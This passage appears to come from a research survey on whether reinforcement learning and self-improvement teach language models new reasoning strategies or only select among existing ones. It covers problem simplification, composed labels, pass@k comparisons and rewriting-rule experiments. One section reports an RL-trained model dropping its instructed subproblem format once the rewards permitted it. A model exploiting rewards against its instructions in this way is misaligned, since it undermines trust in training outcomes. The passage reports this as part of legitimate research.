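The substitution u = xeˣ turns it into ∫ u/(u⁴ + 1) du, which equals ½ arctan(u²) plus a constant. The model missed a question that one simplifying step would have made manageable, despite all its practice on simplified problems. The trained Llama model had similar trouble with integrals that needed an unfamiliar substitution or several techniques together.

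In later work, the training procedure does even more of the simplification. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) gives a rewriting model the problem and its worked solution, and prompts it to make the problem easier by moving intermediate conclusions into the question. In Countdown, this could mean telling the solver to start with 30 − 25 = 5.

### Building answers from their parts

Splitting a problem into parts also produces easier problems. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, used a model's answers to the parts to build training examples for the whole problem. For 1133 + 2244, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the answers 33 and 77 into 3377. The model then trains on the full sum with 3377 as the answer. In the next round, the improved model helps label longer sums.

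The researchers compared this with a direct method, in which the model labels each full problem with its own answer. In grid navigation, the model finds a route through a chain of rooms. In the longest-run task, it finds the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. In Bash, a language for controlling a computer, it writes a chain of commands that process text.

| Task | Initial training | Test problems | Accuracy with direct labels | Accuracy with composed labels |
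|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 1 room | 2–13 rooms | 0% | 80.9% |
| Addition | 3–7 digits | 8–23 digits | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run | 6–10 symbols | 11–83 symbols | 75.9% | 97.6% |
| Bash | single commands | 2–6 commands | 11% or less | 83–94% |

The models for the first three tasks were small networks trained from scratch, and the Bash model was Qwen3.5-2B. Three Qwen models also finished 11 to 17 percentage points higher with composed labels than with direct ones on questions that require several facts, such as what year the person who issued a certain proclamation died.

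### When the improvement stops

Shin and colleagues derive a condition for composed labels to be better than direct ones. Let ε be the share of problems on which the model gets at least one part wrong. Let ξ be the share on which the joining rule would give a wrong answer even if every part were right. Then

share of wrong composed labels ≤ ε + ξ.

Composed labels are therefore more accurate whenever ε + ξ is smaller than the model's error rate on the full problems.

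Mistakes on the parts can add up quickly. Suppose a problem has ten parts and the model is 90% accurate on each. If the mistakes all fall on the same problems, 90% of the composed labels are correct, but if each mistake falls on a different problem, none are. In grid navigation, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached the 80.9% in the table, while one that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

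The joining rule can also fail. For 1160 + 2245, the parts give 33 and 105, which the program joins into 33105 instead of 3405. Average accuracy on the longer sums was 33.5% when the researchers kept these wrong labels, and 93.7% when they rejected every sum in which a digit carries from one part to the next. The trained model could still solve sums with these carries, perhaps because it had learned to carry within the parts.

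A model can fail on some kinds of answer if its training labels leave them out, even when those labels are accurate. In the longest-run task, the strings 01111 and 11200 join to form a run of six 1s, but the rule keeps the longer of the two separate runs and reports four. A filter can reject such cases, and at most 1.2% of the remaining labels were wrong, but none of those labels contains a run longer than the longest run in its parts. The model was 97.6% accurate overall, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half. More rounds of training on the same kind of label would not supply the missing cases.

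The Bash model had a milder version of this problem. It had learned all 119 commands individually, but the researchers kept 30 of them out of the training chains. It averaged 88% on chains of commands it had practised combining and 46% on chains made only of the other 30.

### Composed answers as a start for RL

Composed labels can be useful for RL even when many are wrong. Shin and colleagues trained a small model to apply one or two operations to a string, then tested it on chains of five. With RL alone, the model never sampled a correct answer and so received no reward, and its accuracy was still 0% after it had generated 80 million tokens. A short round of SFT on 512 composed examples, 77% of them correct, raised accuracy to 11.5%. RL then raised it to 19.2% with half as many generated tokens as the RL-only run.

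The benefit was smaller on Python programs that combined three functions, where RL alone could already find some correct answers. RL reached 55.6% with the composed examples first and 54.3% without them, but RL alone needed twice as many generated tokens.

### Whether the model later simplifies unprompted

Neither Simonds and Yoshiyama nor Shin and colleagues measured whether their trained models simplify or split problems without being told to. One could test this directly by giving a model the same prompt before and after training, with no instruction to simplify, and counting the reasoning traces that solve an easier version of the problem and use the result.

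The training methods give little reason to expect a large change. In LADDER, the model writes the variants before RL begins and gets no reward for proposing useful ones. RL then rewards it for solving integrals, whether or not it simplifies them first. Simplification could still become more common if it led to more correct answers.

Shin and colleagues supplied the parts of each problem and the rules for joining the answers. In most of their tasks, the model trained only on the combined answer, so it learned to answer in one pass. On addition, the trained model did far better than the initial model did when given the parts at test time. Joining the initial model's answers scored 23.2% because of the carries. In grid navigation, where the joining rule always holds, the initial model scored 88.6% with the parts supplied, and the trained model scored 80.9% without them.

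*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement, since it rewarded the model for how it split problems. One prompt told the model to list subproblems without solving anything, and another told it to solve them in order and then answer the original question. To earn a reward, a list needed at least three subproblems in the right format, and it usually also had to lead to at least one correct solution.

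The model tended to stop splitting problems into subproblems when the rewards allowed it. Without a required minimum number of subproblems, it stopped producing useful ones and solved the problem directly. When the researchers instead rewarded each list of subproblems based on the average accuracy of the solutions that followed, the model began solving the problem within the list.

Even with the final rewards, the model followed the instructions less often after RL. These are its results on four sets of competition problems:

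| Training | Solutions that worked through each subproblem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 72.1% | 40.7% |
| RL | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| RL that also required an answer to each subproblem | 92.1% | 45.2% |

The middle column relies on explicit labels such as "subproblem 1", so it may miss subproblems that the model used without naming them. But the prompts still specified this format, so the drop gives little reason to think the model would split problems unprompted. Liang and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of ordinary reasoning and splitting. This improved its accuracy with an ordinary prompt, but they did not report how often it split problems under that prompt.

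Song and colleagues also tested the models without the instructions. During RL, the prompt had listed eleven heuristics, including temporary simplification, and told the model to choose one before each major step. When tested with an ordinary prompt, three models averaged 1.1 to 7.0 percentage points higher than copies whose training prompt had asked only for a plan. The 7.0-point gap arose partly because training with the plan-only prompt had made that model worse. The copy trained with the heuristics scored 2.9 points higher than the same model before RL.

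These gains don't show that the models had started to simplify problems. Song and colleagues give one example of the trained behaviour, a problem the model solved by dividing it into cases. They don't report how often any of the three models simplified before or after training.

At least one trained model has simplified a problem without being told to. The Llama model of RRV and colleagues did so on the octagon problem, but it had learned from traces written under explicit instructions to use Pólya's heuristics. Neither LADDER nor compositional self-improvement provides such traces.

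## Reinforcement learning that selects among known strategies

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model that knows several strategies to pick one that suits the problem. The clearest demonstration is *Select and Improve*, in which Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman controlled which strategies a model practised before RL began.

### Matching the strategy to the problem

Each problem is arithmetic modulo 11, with new names for the numbers 0 to 10 so that the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, can rely less on what it already knows. In one problem, e10 means 7, e2 means 3, e8 means 10 and e5 means 4. The model must start from e10, add e2, add e8 and multiply by e5.

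Forward reasoning follows the steps in order. 7 + 3 is 10, then 10 + 10 is 20, which leaves 9, and 9 × 4 is 36, which leaves 3. The answer is e2.

Backward reasoning starts from the unknown answer, x, and undoes the steps in reverse order. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which equals 1 modulo 11. Undoing the two additions then gives 3x − 10 − 3, which must equal the starting value of 7. The solution is again x = 3, but this method is longer and leaves more room for mistakes.

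Half of the problems were of this kind, which the researchers call evaluation. The other half were inversion problems, which gave the final result and asked for the starting value. Backward reasoning is easier for these because it undoes one step at a time with known numbers, while forward reasoning has to carry an unknown through every step.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and the third on both, with the strategy for each problem picked at random. On new problems of the same length, all three scored about 80%. The single-strategy models solved nearly every problem that suited their strategy and 55 to 65% of the others. The mixed model chose its strategy at random, so it used the wrong one about half the time.

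GRPO then trained each version on problems with six to nine steps. These are the results on new problems of that length:

| Strategies shown before RL | All problems, before RL | All problems, after RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

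On these longer problems, the wrong strategy did little better than guessing among 11 symbols, which would give 9%. The forward-only model could have gained about 40 points overall by learning to undo steps one at a time, but RL left its inversion score at about 11%. The mixed model already had both strategies, and within about 40 training steps it was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any of their experiments.

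RL also made the model better at carrying out a strategy. The backward-only model's score on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, although it had only one strategy. The researchers consider selection the main cause of the mixed model's improvement, but the two effects are hard to separate. Judging by the single-strategy models, the mixed model needed both to pass 95%. Perfect choices without better execution would have brought it to about 68%, and better execution with random choices to about 54%.

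The mix of training problems determined how often each strategy appeared. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the traces used forward reasoning. An increase in backtracking after RL on competition mathematics problems could have the same cause, because backtracking helps solve many of those problems.

The experiment has two limitations. First, selection depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times as high, the mixed model finished at only 51 to 54% in three of four runs. That is about what a model with one strategy achieves, so RL may have led the model to use a single strategy for every problem, much as Zhao and colleagues' models settled on a single format. Second, Qwen's pretraining data surely included both kinds of reasoning. Twenty passes through demonstrations of one strategy may have made the other too rare to sample. The stalled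 runs therefore show that RL failed to bring back a strategy missing from the model's recent training, but not what would happen with a strategy that had never been in its training data.

### Base models catch up with more samples

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar limit in ordinary RL runs. It compared the pass@k of base models with that of RL-trained versions, most of which other groups had released. For mathematics, the base models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests were six problem sets ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. It also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

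With one sample per problem, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem.

A small calculation shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its samples. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 99.9%. RL then raises the success rate to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises to 54%, but pass@128 falls to 60%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of split on Minerva, where RL increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with a rate of zero.

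The narrowing increased with training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and their pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling the RL-trained model with more randomness helped a little, but the base model still had a higher pass@k at large k.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k). Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can teach a model new reasoning patterns, whereas current RL methods mostly make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach.

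This work by Yue and colleagues was a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS, but its conclusion is still disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for RL that follows a curriculum.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

One objection to the crossing curves is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the correct one. A base model's pass@1024 could be high even if its reasoning is bad.

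To check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one correct answer reached through correct reasoning.

| Problems | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
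| Mathematics with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, the table leaves out one base-model problem that was too ambiguous to judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and is unlikely to do so by luck. So lucky guesses probably don't explain the main result. The check covers only a handful of AIME problems, so it is weakest where guessing is the greatest worry.

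Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity. For a trace of T tokens, this is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

and a low value means that the model finds the text easy to predict. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The base model gave the RL-trained model's responses perplexities like the lowest ones among its own responses.

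Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average that can hide a rare but decisive step. Suppose the base model gives the first token of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 1 in 10,000 but can easily predict the rest. That first token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, so the trace would still have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never begin it. The pass@k results are better evidence because they show that the base model does produce correct solutions, but they don't show that it uses the same strategies.

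### What sampling never finds

A more theoretical argument for the limit is that RL can reinforce only what the model samples. Wu and colleagues write the goal of RL as a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q(y) is the base model's probability of a trace y and R(y) is its reward, the distribution that best meets this goal is

π(y) = q(y) · exp(β R(y)) / Z,

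where β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A trace with a base probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

Softmax gives every trace a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit applies to strategies too rare to turn up in a training run. The formula also treats each trace separately, but a real update changes parameters that all traces share, so training on one problem can make an unsampled solution to another more likely. This may be how Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model came to solve problems it had previously failed 1,024 times in a row.

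If training followed the formula exactly, it would raise the probability of every correct trace and lower that of every wrong one, so no problem's success rate could fall. The losses that Yue and colleagues observed must therefore come from ways that training departs from the formula, for example by relying on a few samples per problem or by changing parameters that other problems depend on.

Wu and colleagues measured the losses problem by problem. They drew the same number of samples before and after RL, often thousands per problem, and recorded which problems the model answered correctly at least once.

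| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some turnover would occur even if RL had changed nothing, because a model may solve a problem in one test and miss it in another if it rarely solves that problem. But chance would produce gains and losses about equally often. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo are small enough to be due to chance, while the others are probably real.

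The totals also combine very different tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model solved 96% with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%. On a few other tasks, such as a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, the ProRL model did better at every number of attempts tested.

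Wu and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on the same mathematics dataset with either SFT or an RL method called DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%). SFT maintained or increased the number of problems the model solved on all six test sets, while DAPO reduced it on four. Like the result with DeepSeek-R1's traces, this suggests that training on written solutions can widen a model's range, which short RL runs usually don't do.

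### Mathematical moves before and after RL

To see whether RL changes the strategies themselves, Song and colleagues labelled the mathematical moves in each trace. Their scheme has eleven families:

- changing the form of representation, such as from words to algebra
- reinterpreting an object in the problem
- introducing symbols or auxiliary structures
- classifying the problem or restating the goal
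- simplifying the problem temporarily
- dividing it into cases or subproblems
- arguing by contradiction
- using an analogy or a known theorem
- trying particular cases or looking for patterns
- working backwards
- checking and looking back

One illustration is a puzzle about 120 chickens and rabbits with 328 legs. The trace starts with equations for the two unknowns, which count as introducing symbols. It then tests 0, 1 and 2 rabbits, which counts as exploring particular cases, and includes a remark that this will take too long, which counts as looking back. Finally, it eliminates one unknown to find 44 rabbits and 76 chickens, which counts as using a known algebraic tool. A stretch of routine calculation has its own label and does not count as a heuristic.

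Language models did the labelling. To test them, four of the researchers agreed on labels for 48 traces, divided into 1,598 units. The best of six models, Grok-4.1-Fast, had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that penalizes both missed and incorrect labels. Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers' default, scored 70%. Individual labels are therefore often wrong, but totals over a whole trace are more consistent. On 1,370 traces, the two models' totals had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical proportions.

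Each trace's profile is the share of its labels that falls in each family. Song and colleagues drew a neighbourhood around each successful base-model trace, just large enough to include the three other base-model traces with the most similar profiles. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one successful trace from the RL-trained model.

| Base model | Coverage after RL |
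|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.950 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.888 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.871 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.707 |

If RL had changed nothing, expected coverage would be roughly 0.88. Each of the three nearest traces would be about equally likely to come from either model, and a neighbourhood would miss the RL-trained model only if all three came from the base model, which has a probability of about 1/8. By this standard, Olmo is the only one of the four that clearly lost part of its range. Comparisons between two unrelated base models gave much lower coverage, at 0.35 and 0.44.

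A second measure, density, shows how many base-model neighbourhoods a typical trace from the RL-trained model falls into. It would be about 1 if nothing had changed, but it was between 1.2 and 1.5 for all four pairs. After RL, successful traces tended to have the profiles that were already most common in the base model.

These results fit selection well, but the eleven families are too broad to rule out a new method. A method that used familiar moves in an unfamiliar order would have an ordinary profile. Song and colleagues also combine the families when they compare models, and they don't report separately how often simplification occurs.

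### The few tokens that RL changes

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their RL-trained versions one token at a time. The base models answered mathematics problems, and the researchers checked at each position whether the RL-trained version would have preferred a different token. In four pairs of models, this happened at only 1 to 4% of positions. The preferred token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second. The disagreements were concentrated where the base model was most uncertain about how to continue.

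The researchers then replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and the base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the RL-trained model. This was inevitable because both models always chose their most likely token, so the corrected text was what the RL-trained model would have written. In a more informative control, the researchers substituted random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens. This did not improve accuracy and often lowered it, so the particular choices mattered.

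A better test of selection is whether much less training can achieve the same gains. Akgül and colleagues chose 50 problems that a base model solved only some of the time and sampled 20 traces for each. They then trained a small set of added parameters to favour the choices in successful traces and avoid those in failed ones, but only at positions where the base model was uncertain. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two RL-trained versions of the same model, trained on thousands of problems, averaged 41.0% and 48.5%.

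The model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from fifty problems it can already solve, so this is good evidence that most of the gain from RL runs of this kind comes from better use of existing abilities. The failed traces were important too. A smaller Qwen model trained on only the successful traces improved from 29.8% to 39.8% on MATH-500. With the failed traces included, it reached 50.2%, about the same as after RL.

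Small changes can still add up to behaviour that the base model would almost never show. If RL changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token trace, it changes 20 choices. If the base model gives each of these a probability of 25%, it would make all 20 in about one of every trillion samples. The strategy itself may be far more common than that, because many different traces can carry it out, but counting the changed tokens doesn't show how common it is.

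In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems while replacing some of its tokens with those of an RL-trained model. Wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model with some randomness.

| Method | Accuracy with one sample |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
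| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's likeliest token at later disagreements | 14.7% |
| RL-trained model's token at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Each replacement also affected everything the base model wrote after it, and responses became nearly twice as long.

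The RL-trained model usually opened with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. This figure is uncertain because the base model scored only 11.6% when made to start with "Alright, I", and its score without a forced opening varied by about two points between runs. Either way, the later choices contributed more than the opening.

Some of those later choices look like a strategy. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, often just before checking a result. But inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of position reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Tsui's models benefited from the same word because it always came right after a planted error. In ordinary reasoning, the model also has to detect when something needs checking, and RL seems to have improved this ability. Most replacements in successful responses were ordinary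 changes of wording, so reflection is probably only part of the explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the gain doesn't require a loss of variety. With 256 samples, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%, so the RL-trained model's lead again disappeared at large k. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, because it kept more of the base model's variety and still benefited from the RL-trained model's choices. They caution that this doesn't show that RL created reasoning paths the base model lacked.

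### Strategies the model seldom tries

If RL mainly selects among known strategies, its results depend on which strategies appear in the samples. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) studied which strategies Qwen2.5 models have and which they try. They grouped traces by the internal states the models had while processing them, then identified seven candidate strategies from what the traces in each group had in common. They kept a strategy only if both worked examples and a short description reliably led the model to use it, while a generic instruction of the same length did not.

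Five strategies passed: breaking a problem into steps, setting up equations, applying a formula, reasoning backwards, and considering how the answer would change if a condition were different. The same strategies appeared in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. However, a model's samples for any one problem usually clustered around a single strategy.

That habit is a problem when the favoured strategy keeps failing. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes will get an even sum. In a failed trace, the model identifies 2 as the only even prime, counts only the case where both people pick it, and answers 1/36. When the model breaks the problem into steps, it also counts the 25 ways to pick two odd primes and gets 26/36, or 13/18.

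Cui and colleagues gave the model more attempts at problems on which every initial sample had failed. It solved more of them when it switched to the best alternative strategy than when it kept its usual one or sampled without guidance. This comparison is biased in favor of switching, because the researchers chose the best alternative after seeing the results. The failed trace about primes also contained an ordinary oversight, which another attempt with the same strategy might have avoided. Even so, a group of failed samples doesn't prove that a model lacks a workable strategy.

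The researchers built this idea into RL. For each training problem, the model makes two attempts without guidance and two with each of the five strategies. The procedure then allocates the remaining attempts where they are expected to produce the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs. It uses the successful guided traces to train the model to solve the problem without guidance.

Without guidance at test time, the trained model solved 26% of new problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, compared with 17% after ordinary GRPO with the same number of training samples. A version that used five general-purpose instructions, such as to plan or look for an analogy, solved 19%. Of the problems that the new method recovered, the model first solved 73% with a strategy other than its usual one. The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged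 36.9% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% after GRPO and 33.9% before RL.

Ordinary RL can also make a strategy harder to use. As training went on, the model began to use some of the five strategies without instructions. For others, the instructions stopped working before the model had started using the strategy by itself. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues also kept rewarding successful traces produced under the strategy instructions. When they removed this part of the training, the model's outputs became less varied, more groups of samples were entirely correct or entirely incorrect, and final accuracy was lower.

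## Reinforcement learning that builds new procedures from known steps

If RL can combine known steps into new procedures, it does more than select among procedures the model already has. The clearest evidence comes from the string-rewriting puzzles of Abdulsalam and colleagues, who generated all of their small model's pretraining text.

### A small world of rewriting rules

The text consists of letter strings that change by fixed rules. If a rule links c with ae, the model can expand c into ae or contract ae into c. The alphabet has 20 letters with one to three rules each. No two rules share the same longer string, so each longer string contracts to only one letter.

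The researchers pretrained a 12-layer network on random chains of 5 to 50 such moves that don't work toward any goal. Each line applies exactly one rule and gives the current string, the move and the new string, which starts the next line.

The researchers then used RL to train the model to reach a goal. They picked a letter, expanded it repeatedly, and had the model contract the resulting string back to that letter. A trace earned a reward of 1 if each line started where the previous one ended and the last line gave the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether the moves followed the rules, so a trace with an invalid move could also earn it.

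The difficulty came from a cap of 256 tokens on each trace. A solution with one rule per line fits under the cap at level 1, but is one line too long at level 2 and two lines too long at level 3. RL used only levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems from level 1, while the tests went up to level 5.

Before RL, the model got 1,024 attempts at each of 16 test problems per level. It solved ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had never practised on them.

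### How the shortcuts appeared

To fit a long solution under the cap, the model has to do more than one contraction per line. Suppose the rules allow ae → c and bc → a. Contracting bae normally takes two lines, from bae to bc and from bc to a. After RL, the model could go from bae to a in one line, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. A parallel contraction does two independent contractions at once, such as turning dffae into bc by contracting dff to b and ae to c. The pretraining text contained neither kind of shortcut. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every line the model wrote, and they labelled any other departure from the rules as spurious.

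At first, RL mainly made the model better at ordinary contractions, and the shortcuts appeared later. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and overtook ordinary ones around iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions emerged later still. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, it was mostly reusing macros from earlier checkpoints.

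RL training included no level 4 or 5 problems, so the model could not have learned the shortcuts from them. It probably learned them on easier problems. A level 1 problem doesn't need a shortcut, but a trace with a valid one still earns the reward, and the model can later use several shortcuts together on a harder problem. The first shortcuts may have been slips that happened to be correct. Each of their tokens must already have been among the model's five most likely choices, because RL sampled only from those five.

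The cap also affects how to interpret the result, because the base model had trained on every rule that the hard problems required and might have solved some of them in the ordinary way with a longer limit. RL added a shorter procedure, which the cap made necessary.

### Chains in the pretraining text

The pretraining text contained no shortcuts, but it determined whether RL could produce them. Abdulsalam and colleagues showed this by varying a number, ρ, that multiplies the weight of each contraction when the next move is chosen at random. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4, its value in the main experiment. Raising ρ makes contractions more common overall and produces more runs of consecutive contractions.

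After pretraining with a low ρ, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. With a higher ρ, it developed more of them, and earlier. To find out whether the overall frequency of contractions or their runs mattered, the researchers built a control text with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 text, but fewer in a row. The model pretrained on this text behaved much like the one pretrained with ρ = 1.

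The model therefore had to see contractions follow one another, not just see more of them. This makes sense because a macro skips the middle of such a sequence. This is a single comparison at one frequency, but it is unusually direct evidence about how pretraining text affects what RL can build.

### What the failed traces add

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model with rejection fine-tuning, using the same problems and the same checker. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it. It produced some valid shortcuts but many more spurious moves, so the model was trying plenty of shortcuts without learning which ones were valid.

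The formula for the advantage in GRPO suggests why. Suppose that n of the G traces for a question succeed. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so each trace gets an advantage of

- √((G − n)/n) if it succeeds,
- −√(n/(G − n)) if it fails.

Now take any feature of a trace, such as a particular shortcut, that occurs in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the traces that contain it gives

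k₊√((G − n)/n) − k₋√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) · (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)).

The part in brackets is the feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures. The factor in front is the same for every feature in the group. Here is an example with 16 samples and 4 successes:

| Feature | In successes | In failures | Difference under GRPO | Share of rejection fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
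| Valid shortcut | 3 of 4 | 1 of 12 | 3/4 − 1/12 = +0.67 | 75% |
| Spurious move | 2 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25 | 50% |

GRPO makes the model more likely to use the shortcut and less likely to make the spurious move, but half of the traces used for rejection fine-tuning train the model to make the spurious move.

With enough samples, rejection fine-tuning would also discourage the spurious move, because it occurs in 11 of the 16 traces overall but in only half of the successful ones. In practice, training uses small groups, with only four traces each in these runs. If all four contain the same error and one succeeds anyway, GRPO's updates on the error cancel out, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat it.

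The derivation omits some parts of GRPO, including the penalty for moving away from the base model. GRPO and rejection fine-tuning also update the model in different ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the failed traces. Running GRPO without its negative advantages would be a more direct test. Still, rejection fine-tuning produced many more spurious moves than GRPO, as the derivation predicts.

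### The same test in a pretrained model

In the grammar, every macro is a fixed string, so the small model could have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of gates that combine true-or-false values, and the task is to simplify it. Suppose g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". Then g₁ is always false, so g₂ equals A. The ordinary solution takes two lines, while a macro simplifies A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) directly to A.

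Qwen's training data almost certainly included Boolean algebra, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one gate per line, using examples that contained none of the macros below. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded correct final answers given within 128 tokens.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose ordinary solutions fit under the cap. It rarely solved those with longer ordinary solutions, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, with only 16 samples, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that required it to save one line, 20 of 40 that required two, 6 of 40 that required three and 4 of 40 that required four. Every step in these solutions was valid.

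| Simplification | Required in RL training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

Every problem used new variable names, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising strings. It also extended the idea to a simplification that training had never required, and used it in 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied. All the simplifications it used contain a part that is always true or always false. It never used the one in the last row, which is just as valid but has no such part. The model had learned to remove constant parts in one step, which is narrower than a general ability to combine steps.

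The claim that RL built something new is also harder to support here than in the grammar, because Qwen may have already learned these simplifications under their usual names and connected them with the meaningless tokens during RL. However, Qwen used none of them after SFT alone, so RL at least enabled it to use them in the new notation.

### Functions learned one at a time

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition on 25 functions that change strings. The functions had uninformative names such as func_16, which removes repeated neighbouring letters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first saw the definitions and wrote traces that applied one function at a time. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the correct traces. To predict an output, the model now had to remember what each function did.

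The second stage used problems that combined two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing their definitions. The model trained on combinations of some functions and was tested on combinations of the others.

| Second stage | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
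| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy with four functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two. Neither practising single functions nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs produced this improvement.

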